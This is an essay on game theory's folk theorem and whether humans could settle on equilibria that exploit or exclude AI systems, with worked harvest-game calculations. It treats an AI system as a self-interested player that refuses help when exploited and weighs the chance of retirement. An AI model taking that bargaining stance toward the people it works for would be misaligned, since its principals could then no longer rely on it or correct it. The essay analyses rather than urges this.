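# The folk theorem and social equilibria that exclude AI: what selects them and whether they last

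## Moral rules as equilibria, and what excluding AI means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. According to the folk theorem, one of its best-known results, parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain a very wide range of arrangements if they care enough about the future. Some of these arrangements are generous to everyone, and some are harsh to a few. Several philosophers and economists use this result to explain morality. On their account, a society's moral rules are one of many arrangements that could have held, and people follow the rules because doing so benefits them as long as others do the same.

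AI systems now work alongside humans. If moral rules are equilibria, humans could settle on rules that treat AI systems as partners. They could also cooperate with one another and exclude AI, either by taking its work and giving almost nothing back or by not dealing with it at all.

### Two farmers and a harvest

The account is older than game theory. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither has any affection for the other or counts on gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

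Hume thought it hopeless to try to make people less selfish, but he described how selfish people can still come to help each other. A farmer who will need help again has a reason to help his neighbour now, because the neighbour will return the favour in the hope of getting another, and because a farmer who breaks his word can expect nobody to trust him afterwards.

To make the reasoning exact, suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. Each year is one round, and each farmer decides whether to help without knowing what the other will do. The table lists your payoff first and your neighbour's second.

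| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You help** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You refuse** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game, which the economist Ken Binmore defines in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) as any situation in which people or animals interact. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well each outcome serves a player's goals, whatever they are. A strategy is a player's plan of action. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

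If the farmers meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to refuse. You do better by refusing whether your neighbour helps (3 against 2) or refuses (0 against −1). Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a large literature once treated it as the core problem of human cooperation. Binmore thinks that was a mistake. In his view, the one-off dilemma is as unfavourable to cooperation as a game can be, and a species that only ever played it would never have become social.

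But the farmers meet every year, with no known last year. This makes it a repeated game, so their strategies can depend on what happened before. Suppose both farmers follow the plan "help until the other refuses, then never help again". A farmer who keeps to the plan gets 2 every year, while one who cheats gets 3 this year and 0 every year after.

Which is better depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. A steady 2 is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 3, so keeping the plan is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. A farmer who values next year's harvest at least half as much as this year's therefore does better by keeping the plan.

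But mutual refusal is still an equilibrium of the repeated game. If your neighbour will refuse every year whatever you do, you lose 1 by helping and gain nothing. So the same two farmers, with the same fields and patience, can end up helping each other and filling their barns, or refusing and letting corn rot. In either case, neither can do better by acting differently alone.

### From Hume's conventions to Binmore's game of life

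In *Of the origin of justice and property*, an earlier section of the same book, Hume gave a similar explanation of why people respect one another's belongings. Goods are scarce and easy to carry off, and natural affection does little to protect them, because people care most about themselves, then about family and friends, and only weakly about strangers. Greed itself holds greed back once people see that they keep more by leaving others' goods alone, provided that others do the same.

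Hume called this a convention and denied that it rests on a promise, since promising is itself a convention that people had to develop. The convention grows slowly, as people learn from experience how breaking it harms them. Talk of justice, property and rights makes sense only once the convention exists. Moral feeling comes later still, when people who already had an interest in keeping promises begin to disapprove of those who break them.

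Some 230 years later the American philosopher David Lewis put this into the language of game theory in his book *Convention* (1969). According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis presented his analysis as following the lines of Hume's, and took his starting point from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on games of coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition. A regular pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention in a population when:

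- everyone follows it and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants all to follow it, provided that nearly all do;
- everyone would have wanted all to follow some rival pattern instead, had nearly all been following that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Every convention in this sense is an equilibrium. The clause about a rival pattern captures how conventions are arbitrary. People drive on the right because others do, and the left would have worked as well. *Convention for One* (2026), which argues that a single person can have conventions too, describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

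The definition fits the farmers badly because Lewis was thinking of coordination problems, in which people mostly want the same thing, whereas each farmer would like to receive help without giving any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics, including the economist Robert Sugden, deny that a convention has to solve a coordination problem. Sugden's examples include conventions of reciprocity, such as cooperating with a partner as long as the partner cooperates, which could take hold among people who face the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Sugden's wider sense is more useful for studying how humans deal with AI, where interests conflict as well as overlap. In this sense, a convention is an equilibrium that a population follows because its members expect one another to follow it, though another equilibrium was possible.

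Binmore extends the idea to the whole of a society's moral life. He calls the full range of people's repeated dealings the "game of life", and he takes a social contract to be the set of common understandings by which people settle on one of that game's many equilibria. They have to settle on an equilibrium because nobody outside society can enforce anything else. Police officers and judges are players too, and laws are conventions written down carefully. If officials' duties ran against their incentives, the system would stop working in the long run.

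Binmore's evidence comes partly from anthropology. Hunter-gatherer societies that lived far apart shared food, especially meat, on very equal terms. He adds that their members secretly hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it, and he attributes their usual compliance to the threat of punishment by the rest of the group. Secret hoarding suggests that generosity alone didn't sustain the rule, but it is weaker evidence that self-interest fully explains why people followed it, since people can cheat on a rule they also believe in.

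An old objection is that this leaves out what is moral about morality. Binmore quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's version: "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous." In a related dispute, Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who break them act against what others expect and want, and others then reproach or distrust them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational people could follow a convention without ever thinking that anyone *ought* to.

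Gilbert's reply seems right as an objection to the claim that a moral rule is nothing more than an equilibrium. It does little to weaken the more modest claim that a moral rule will not last if people each have reason to abandon it. The modest claim is explanatory. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of psychological research on morality as agreement, separates theories of how people ought to behave from theories of how moral thinking works, and discusses Binmore's work under the latter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* also treats explaining the function and general features of morality as a use of game theory in its own right. A reader who believes that AI systems deserve good treatment can therefore accept the modest claim, because an arrangement can be stable and still be wrong.

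### When an AI system is a player

Nothing so far requires the players to be human. Economists infer payoffs from behaviour, assigning a larger number to an outcome if a player reliably picks it over another. As Binmore explains, they can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising something without assuming any motives, selfish or otherwise. Biologists use the same method for songbirds, which sing in early spring as if they had worked out that announcing a territory avoids needless fights. Natural selection produced this behaviour without any reasoning by the birds, and a process that keeps moving towards higher payoffs can stop only at an equilibrium.

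An AI system therefore needs goals, in the sense that it favours some outcomes over others consistently enough for an observer to infer its payoffs from its behaviour. This is a weak requirement that even a thermostat arguably meets.

To take part in reciprocity, an AI system also has to respond to how others treat it. If a farmer helps every year whatever the neighbour does, the neighbour does best by accepting the help and giving none. The farmer then gets −1 a year and the neighbour gets 3. An AI system that worked equally well for people who kept their side of a bargain and people who didn't would be in the farmer's position, and self-interested humans would have no reason to offer it anything.

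An agent needs memory, or an equivalent, to respond to how it is treated. For related reasons, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on long-running agents that keep track of their situation, remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour. A chatbot that starts every conversation from nothing cannot withhold help from somebody who cheated it yesterday. Its developer could keep the record and change how the chatbot behaves, but then the developer looks like the player. Similarly, if an agent faithfully pursues its owner's aims, its behaviour reveals what the owner wants, so it makes more sense to count the owner as the player and the agent as a tool. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system is a player or a tool, and the answer may well differ between systems.

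Consciousness is not part of either requirement. A system could have stable goals and respond sharply to bad treatment without feeling anything, or have experiences and still be unable to change what it does. Leibo and colleagues also set consciousness aside when they discuss personhood, which they treat as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers. They point out that courts can arrest a ship and hear a lawsuit against it, and that New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Neither the ship nor the river is treated this way because anyone found it to be conscious. However, something can have legal standing without being a player. The river has rights, but it cannot refuse to cooperate with people who pollute it.

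### Exploitation, neglect and inclusion

The same game, with the same invented numbers, can be played by humans in place of one farmer and an AI system that meets both requirements in place of the other. A player's floor (its minmax payoff) is the lowest average payoff the others can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. The floor here is 0 for both sides, because either can stop helping, and the worst the other can then do is stop too. The game leaves out harsher measures, such as shutting a system down.

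Humans help one another in every row of the table. The payoffs are averages per round from the dealings between humans and AI.

| Arrangement | What the two sides do | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Both help in every round | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation | AI helps in every round, humans in two rounds out of five | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Neglect | Neither helps | 0 | 0 |

The exploitation figures are totals over five rounds. The AI system loses 5 by helping and receives 6, a net gain of 1. Humans receive 15 and lose 2, a net gain of 13.

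Under inclusion, humans and AI cooperate and both get well above their floors. Exclusion covers every equilibrium in which humans cooperate with one another but do not give AI a partner's share, which includes the other two rows, exploitation and neglect. Under exploitation, AI works for humans and gets little more than its floor. Under neglect, humans and AI don't cooperate, and both forgo the gains.

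Exploitation and neglect give humans opposite incentives about including AI. Moving from neglect to inclusion would gain each side 2 a round, so nobody has an interest in defending neglect itself. But humans would lose 0.6 a round by moving from exploitation to inclusion. An argument for including AI that appeals to self-interest is therefore much easier to make against neglect than against exploitation.

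AI systems are legally property today. A company or a person owns the software and the machines it runs on, and the system owns nothing and cannot go to court. This resembles exploitation, and may already be exploitation for any system that is a player, though the term doesn't apply to a system that is only a tool. If Hume is right that property is the product of a convention, the rule that makes AI something to own is part of the arrangement that needs explaining, and it could change. A society could also change only part of the rule. Leibo and colleagues propose splitting up the bundle of rights and duties that makes up personhood, so that an AI system could, for example, make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote.

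If the players are patient enough, all three arrangements in the table can be equilibria. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, writes of an "embarrassingly large number" of cooperative equilibria in human life generally, and argues that fairness evolved as a way to choose among them. Requiring efficiency, in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, rules out neglect but not exploitation, because at payoffs of 2.6 and 0.2 the AI system can gain only if humans give something up. The theory so far does not determine whether the arrangement includes AI.

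## What the folk theorem proves and why it allows exclusion

When players are patient, the folk theorem allows any division of the gains from a repeated game that gives every player more than its floor. This includes an equal division between humans and AI, as well as one that leaves AI barely above its floor.

### Feasible payoffs, the floor and enough patience

The stage game is the game that the players repeat. A list of average payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for example by playing one outcome in two of every three rounds and another in the third.

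In symbols, player i's floor is:

floorᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff)

A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it makes its best reply to their actions. No equilibrium gives a player less than its floor, because a player getting less could do better by making its best reply in every round.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the theorem for players who discount the future. For any feasible list of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its floor, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players' discount factors are close enough to 1.

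The average is discounted and equals (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …), where x₀ is the payoff in the current round, x₁ the payoff in the next, and so on. Multiplying by 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2. To reach the listed payoffs exactly, the players may need a random device that everyone can see, such as a coin toss. Without one, they can still get as close as they like.

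How patient players must be depends on the game and on the payoffs they are aiming for. In one Prisoner's Dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin work through, if δ is below 1/2, players defect in every round of every equilibrium. At exactly 1/2, many more equilibria appear, including one with permanent cooperation. The theorem also has many versions, which differ in their definitions of an equilibrium, an outcome and "many", and in how they add up an endless stream of payoffs (Rasmusen 1992).

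The harvest game between humans and AI illustrates how wide a range of outcomes the theorem allows. The payoffs, with the human payoff first, are (2, 2) if both help, (3, −1) if only AI helps, (−1, 3) if only humans help and (0, 0) if neither does.

On a graph with the human payoff on the horizontal axis and the AI payoff on the vertical axis, these four points are the corners of a kite, with (0, 0) at the bottom left, (2, 2) at the top right and the one-sided outcomes at the other two corners. Every point on or inside the kite is feasible. Each side's floor is 0, so humans get less than their floor to the left of the vertical axis, and AI gets less than its floor below the horizontal axis. Removing those parts leaves a smaller four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3).

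At the corner (8/3, 0), humans get the most they can while AI still gets its floor. The players reach it by mixing rounds of mutual help with rounds in which only AI helps, so that AI's average is zero. If p is the share of rounds with mutual help, AI's average is 2p − (1 − p), which is zero when p = 1/3. Humans then get 2 in a third of the rounds and 3 in the rest, for an average of 8/3 (about 2.67).

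Patient players can sustain any payoffs inside this shape. The shape is symmetric, so for every equilibrium in which humans exploit AI, there is another in which AI exploits humans to the same degree. The theorem guarantees each player only the floor payoff.

### Agree on a path and punish whoever leaves it

In the proof, everyone plans to follow a schedule of actions that produces the payoffs on the list. If one player ever departs from the schedule, the others hold that player at its floor forever.

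Let g be the most a player can gain in one round by departing from the schedule, and let d be the amount by which its average payoff on the schedule exceeds its floor. A player who departs gains at most g now and loses roughly d in every later round. Those losses are worth dδ/(1 − δ) today, which grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while g stays the same. A patient enough player therefore follows the schedule. The argument works for any schedule with d above zero, however unequal the division.

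The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the idea before anyone wrote it up formally. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's economics prize, several of them conjectured in the 1950s that rational players could cooperate if a Prisoner's Dilemma went on long enough. Schelling wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a cheat would lose the chance of further agreements, which is worth more than the gain from cheating.

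Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, finds traces of the folk theorem in a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Sorin credits the mathematician Robert Aumann with the first explicit definition of the infinitely repeated game, in a 1959 paper. Aumann's result in that paper was more demanding than the folk theorem because it characterised the outcomes that survive even when groups of players can change their strategies together.

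In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), Aumann explained the theorem with a game between Rowena and Colin. In each round, Rowena can either give each of them 10 or take 100 and leave Colin with 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to accept the division or cancel it, and if he cancels, both get nothing. If they play only once, the only equilibrium is for Rowena to take 100 and Colin to accept.

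If they play forever, the even division also becomes an equilibrium, because Colin can threaten to cancel every later division if Rowena is ever greedy. Sharing evenly is then worth 10/(1 − δ) to her and being greedy once is worth 100, so she shares if δ is at least 0.9. Aumann sums this up by saying that repetition enables cooperation.

The greedy division is still an equilibrium, however. If Rowena takes 100 in every round and Colin always accepts, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, no matter how patient they are. Sorin notes that the theorem shows that repetition makes cooperation possible, and that ensuring cooperation is a different problem. Aumann and Sorin proved a result about ensuring cooperation in 1989, but only for two players whose interests coincide, and with added assumptions about limited memory.

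Colin's threat has a weakness, because cancelling costs him money too. If Rowena took 100 anyway, he would have no reason to cancel for ever. Much of the later work on the theorem replaces such threats with credible ones, meaning punishments that the players would have reason to carry out. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses an equilibrium of the stage game as the punishment, so no player has reason to depart from it. But this punishment can only support payoffs better than those of the stage-game equilibrium, which may be well above the players' floors.

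In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, closed this gap for players who don't discount the future. In their equilibria, players punish a cheat just long enough to wipe out the gain, and anyone who fails to punish is punished next. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to players who do discount. With two players, each holds the other at its floor for a set number of rounds after any departure, then both return to the schedule. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. With three or more players, the proof also needs a way to reward the punishers, which not every game allows.

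None of this makes much difference in the harvest game. Mutual refusal is the equilibrium of the stage game and gives each side exactly its floor, so Friedman's simple punishment is also the harshest available. But both sides lose the gains from cooperation under this punishment, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk after a departure may decide to skip a punishment that hurts them all.

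### How patient an exploited AI has to be

Suppose that AI helps in every round and humans help in every second round. Over two rounds, humans get 2 from the round of mutual help and 3 from the round in which only AI helps, for an average of 2.5. AI gets 2 and −1, for an average of 0.5. If either side departs from the schedule, both refuse to help from then on. The numbers are invented, so the thresholds below illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real system's patience.

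Helping lowers AI's own payoff by 1, so refusing raises it by exactly 1 in any round. AI gets 3 instead of 2 in a round of mutual help, and 0 instead of −1 in a round where it would have helped alone. But it then gives up the rest of the schedule, whose value depends on which kind of round comes next.

If AI is helping alone, the next round is mutual help, so the rest of the schedule is worth 2δ − δ² + 2δ³ − … = (2δ − δ²)/(1 − δ²). AI keeps helping if this is at least 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

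If the current round is one of mutual help, AI's next turn is to help for nothing. The rest of the schedule is worth less:

−δ + 2δ² − δ³ + … = (2δ² − δ)/(1 − δ²)

This is at least 1 when 3δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ (1 + √13)/6, which is about 0.77. AI has to be willing to help in both kinds of round, so it needs patience of at least about 0.77. The temptation to stop is greatest when humans are helping, because AI can take their help and leave just before the round in which it helps and they don't.

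Humans need much less patience. They are tempted to refuse only in rounds of mutual help, and refusing would lose them a series of future payoffs that starts with 3. Their condition is 3δ² + 3δ − 1 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least about 0.26. The threshold under equal cooperation was 1/3 for both sides, so exploitation lowers it for the exploiter and raises it for the victim.

The table adds two harsher schedules. In all four rows, AI helps in every round, humans spread their help as evenly as they can, and the punishment is permanent refusal.

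| Humans help in | Human average | AI average | δ that AI needs | δ that humans need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One round in two | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Two rounds in five | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| One round in three | 2.67 | 0 | No δ below 1 is enough | 0.25 |

The last row is the corner of the graph where AI gets exactly its floor. AI has nothing to lose there by leaving, so it will leave for any immediate gain. Humans can get closer to 8/3 the more patient AI is, but they can't reach it. The theorem for players who discount the future therefore requires payoffs strictly above the floor.

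A simpler rule covers the whole range if the two sides use a public random draw. Suppose that AI always helps, that a draw at the start of each round decides whether humans help too, and that AI's average payoff is v. AI still saves 1 by refusing, and it loses an expected v in each later round, worth vδ/(1 − δ) today. It therefore keeps helping if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + v)

For v = 2 this gives 1/3, as before. For v = 0.5 it gives 2/3, and for v = 0.2 it gives 5/6. The last two values are lower than the 0.77 and 0.91 in the table because, with a random draw, AI never knows that the next round will be a bad one. The required δ still rises towards 1 as v falls towards zero, so harsher exploitation of AI requires AI to be more patient.

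Solving the rule for v gives v ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The right-hand side is the least that humans have to leave AI under this arrangement. An AI system with δ = 0.9 will keep working for an average of about 0.11 a round, but one with δ = 0.5 needs at least 1.

Patience here includes the chance that there will be a next round. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, one thing that makes cooperation hard to sustain is a high probability that the relationship will end for outside reasons. If an AI system faces a 20% chance of retirement after every round, its δ cannot be above 0.8, however much it cares about the future. It would accept the schedule in which humans help every second time, but not the one in which they help two times in five.

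Impatience is not good for AI, because if δ is below 1/3, AI will refuse under equal cooperation as well. The impatience that makes an AI system hard to exploit also makes it hard to have as a partner, and if humans cannot rely on it, they may stop helping it altogether.

Humans' dealings with one another are a separate repeated game, in which the farmers' plan of helping until the other refuses works if δ is at least 1/3. People can follow that plan among themselves while following any of the schedules above with AI. As long as a breach in one game has no effect on the other, nobody gains by departing from either, so the combination is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore allows full cooperation among humans with almost nothing for AI. However, this treats humanity as a single player in its dealings with AI, and keeping many separate people to one schedule is harder.

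### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

Neglect is even easier to sustain because it requires no patience. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium here for the same reason as between the two farmers, and it remains one at every value of δ, including zero. It lies at the corner (0, 0), where both sides get exactly their floors.

The theorem also covers arrangements that are nearly as wasteful. Humans and AI could help each other in one round out of ten, chosen by a public draw, and refuse in the rest. Each would get 0.2 on average. By the same calculation as before, the arrangement holds if both have a δ of at least 5/6. Both would gain by helping more often, but neither can make that happen alone.

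Jessica Taylor's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an extreme example of this. In a fictional dialogue, 100 prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that goes from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. Everyone wants it to be cooler, and they could have a pleasant 30 degrees if they all chose the lowest setting. Yet it is an equilibrium for all of them to set their dials to 99 and suffer, round after round.

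Under the prisoners' rule, the required setting is normally 99, but it is 100 in the round after anyone sets a dial below the requirement. A prisoner who turns down to 30 lowers the average from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees for one round, but makes the next round one degree hotter than it would have been. A patient prisoner therefore leaves the dial at 99.

The folk theorem's conditions also hold. If the other 99 prisoners all choose 100, a prisoner does best by choosing 30, which gives 99.3 degrees. That is the floor in this game, and 99 degrees is slightly better.

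Readers of the post found this hard to accept, and several asked why anyone would punish a prisoner who had just made the place cooler. The prisoners do so because the rule also punishes anyone who refuses to take part. A prisoner who chooses 30 instead of 100 cools the room by 0.7 degrees in that round, but keeps the next round at 100 when it would have returned to 99. Given what the others will do, a prisoner with a δ of at least 0.7 gains nothing by refusing.

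A better objection is that the arrangement is fragile. One reader noted that if two prisoners keep their dials at 30 while the other 98 punish them at 100, the temperature is 98.6 degrees, already better than 99. Two people who trust each other can break the equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by a player who changes strategy alone, and others would have good reason to join them. Taylor accepts part of this criticism in the dialogue, where one character concedes that a prisoner who has just seen somebody break the rule should expect it to happen again, and that the standard concept of equilibrium doesn't account for such learning.

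The example separates two kinds of bad equilibrium. A joint move that benefits everyone who makes it can break the prisoners' arrangement or neglect. Exploitation would survive even the stricter test that Aumann used in 1959, at least with humans and AI as the only two players, because AI can gain only at the expense of humans.

Taylor also points out that adding a new way to punish lowers the players' floors, which makes more bad equilibria possible. If humans in the harvest game could harm AI as well as refuse to help it, AI's floor would fall below 0, and equilibria in which AI gets even less would become possible.

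### A folk theorem for people who follow AI advice

A recent version of the theorem makes AI systems the players. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a large population of people or software agents who play many copies of the same game at once. Each of these clients uses one of a few providers, such as language models, and plays the strategy that provider recommends. A provider's payoff is the total payoff of its clients.

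This changes the outcome even without repetition if some provider advises people on both sides of the same game. Shaki and colleagues give the example of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One provider advises 90% of the players in each role, and another advises the remaining 10%.

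Independent players would all defect in this game. In the only equilibrium with the two providers, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. The small provider tells its clients to defect, because they mostly meet the large provider's cooperators. The small provider's clients, who are the minority, take advantage of this cooperation and get −0.4 on average, while the large provider's clients get −2.3.

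Shaki and colleagues prove that providers in the repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs above their floors, to within any margin, if they are patient enough. The result is for ε-equilibria, in which a provider might still gain by deviating, but by no more than a small amount ε chosen in advance.

The hard part of the proof is working out whom to punish. Providers see what players did, but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver after a robbery. Each names one of the other two. If the accusations form a circle, all three go free with a payoff of 0. If two name the third, the third loses 2.1 and the two accusers gain 1 each.

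Three providers each advise 80% of the people in one role and 10% in each of the other two. The circle gives every provider 0, which is above its floor, but a provider could gain in any single round by telling some clients to break the circle. If 1% too many burglars name the planner, everyone can tell that some provider has cheated, but nobody can tell which one, because all three advise burglars.

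*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) deals with a related problem, in which players see only a public signal of what the others did. Its central condition is that cheating by one player must never produce the same pattern of signals as cheating by another. The theorem doesn't cover the new case, because a provider has infinitely many ways to divide instructions among its clients.

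Shaki and colleagues solve the problem by inspecting one provider at a time. The inspected provider mostly follows the schedule, but at secret random moments it makes a test move, giving all its clients in the same role the same instruction. Everyone knows how many clients the provider has, and therefore how large a disturbance it could cause alone.

If another provider cheats often, some of its cheating will coincide with a test, and the disturbance will be too large for the inspected provider to have caused alone. That clears the inspected provider, and the inspection moves on to the next provider. If the inspected provider is the one cheating, disturbances will happen more often than the tests can explain, and the others then hold it to its floor for a fixed number of rounds.

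The proof assumes that clients always obey and never switch provider. Shaki and colleagues defend obedience as an approximation, citing evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment. They note that if clients could leave, providers would have to think about keeping them. They describe the work as theoretical and forward-looking rather than a claim about systems in use.

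The theorem is weaker evidence about excluding AI than it first looks. The providers are players in the mathematical sense, but their payoffs depend only on how well their clients do. Nothing in the model is good or bad for the AI system itself, so humans can't exploit it or treat it as a partner. In the previous section's terms, such a provider is closer to a tool that serves a large group of people at once.

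In this model, human clients are the ones who could be excluded. The floor protects a provider's total but guarantees nothing to any individual client. Because clients always obey, a provider could have some of them accept losses so that others gain more.

A model of AI as a party with interests would have to give the provider its own payoff, such as computing power or continued operation, that can fall while its clients do well. The ordinary folk theorem already applies to repeated games of that kind. If the players are patient enough, it would again allow equilibria in which the AI system does well and others in which it gets little more than its floor.

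## What enforcement an excluding equilibrium needs

The harvest game between humans and AI treats humanity as a single player that either helps AI or refuses. In practice people decide separately, and under neglect each person gives up something useful by refusing. A society that wants nobody to deal with AI therefore needs an embargo with a penalty large enough to deter individuals from breaking it.

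### How useful AI can become before an embargo fails

Suppose a human earns u per round from other humans and could earn an additional v per round by also dealing with AI. Each round the human deals with AI, other people find out with probability q. If they do, they permanently shun the offender starting the next round. The offender then loses u but can still deal with AI.

A human who respects the embargo gets u in every round, which is worth u/(1 − δ). One who breaks it in every round gets v forever, worth v/(1 − δ), and also gets u until the others find out. The chance of escaping notice for another round is 1 − q, so this last part is worth u/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Respecting the embargo is at least as good if

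u/(1 − δ) ≥ v/(1 − δ) + u/(1 − δ(1 − q))

which simplifies to

u·qδ/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ v

Let u, the payoff from mutual help in the harvest game, be 2, and let δ be 0.9. Like the earlier numbers, these are invented. If detection is certain, the embargo fails once v passes 1.8. If others notice a breach only one time in ten, it fails once v passes about 0.95.

The result depends heavily on what the offender loses by being shunned. If humans can also cut the offender off from AI, for example by closing accounts or seizing machines, the offender loses both u and v, and the condition becomes u·qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ v. The table compares the two cases.

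| Chance of detection per round | Highest v if the offender keeps AI | Highest v if the offender loses AI too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the middle column, no amount of patience or policing can raise the limit to u. Once AI is worth as much to a person as everybody else put together, that person would rather have AI and no human partners than human partners and no AI. Mutual help with AI is worth 2 in the harvest game, so an embargo that relies on shunning alone would fail there even with perfect detection. An embargo on a very useful AI can last only if humans control access to the AI.

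If AI can choose whom to work for, exploiting it also requires enforcement among humans. Each human would gain by offering slightly better terms than the others and getting more of AI's work, much as a firm gains by breaking a wage-fixing cartel. The same conditions apply, with v as the extra gain from outbidding everyone else.

### Punishing people who fail to punish

The calculation assumes that people will shun an offender. But people who shun an offender also lose the gains from mutual help, so the offender's friends have a reason to quietly keep exchanging help with them.

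Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish at a loss to themselves provide a public good, and others can enjoy the benefits while leaving the punishing to them. The rule can also cover people who fail to punish, as it does among Taylor's caged prisoners, so that everyone shuns anyone who deals with AI or with a person they ought to shun.

*Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pęski and Szentes, 2012) shows how such a rule can sustain itself among humans. In the model, people meet at random, one as employer and the other as worker, and every hire is profitable for both. Each person has a fixed physical colour, black or white, and a "social colour" that carries some information about past hires. Neither colour affects productivity. Without social colours, the only equilibrium is for employers to hire everyone they meet.

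In the model, an employer who hires somebody may take on that worker's physical or social colour. A white employer can acquire a black social colour by hiring a black worker, or a white worker who has a black social colour. If other white people avoid anyone with a black social colour, the employer has a selfish reason to turn both workers away. People discriminate because their own group would otherwise discriminate against them, even though nobody in the model dislikes anybody.

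The model also gives the profit needed for an employer to break the rule. Let L be the value to a white employer of having a white social colour rather than a black one. Let γ be the chance that a hire affects the employer's social colour, and α the chance that, if it does, the employer takes on the worker's physical colour rather than the worker's social colour. The employer hires a black worker with a white social colour only if the profit from that job exceeds γαL. For a white worker with a black social colour, the threshold is γ(1 − α)L. Employers will therefore still break the rule for a profitable enough job, just as people will break the embargo for a useful enough AI.

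Pęski and Szentes compare this to the idea of pollution in the Indian caste system, where a person who accepts food from a polluted person becomes polluted too. They also cite a 1952 study of West Virginia coal miners, in which white miners sat next to black miners on the miners' buses but refused to sit next to the same men on interstate buses. The white miners' behavior fits a rule that depends on who is watching better than a fixed dislike, though this is only one case.

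In a companion paper, Pęski and Szentes find that exclusion of this kind can be stable even though everyone gives up profitable deals. Under certain conditions, only discriminatory equilibria are stable, meaning that people return to them after a small disturbance, and the colour-blind equilibrium is unstable.

The "anything else" in the title of Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, could include an embargo on AI. But an embargo may not need elaborate rules for punishment if people punish without calculating whether they benefit. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people punish non-cooperators even when they will never meet them again. Whether anyone would be angry enough to punish a neighbour for using an AI system probably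 depends on whether they see it as a betrayal.

### Gintis's objection

The economist Herbert Gintis thinks Binmore was wrong to rest a theory of justice on the folk theorem. In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), he argues that the theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance.

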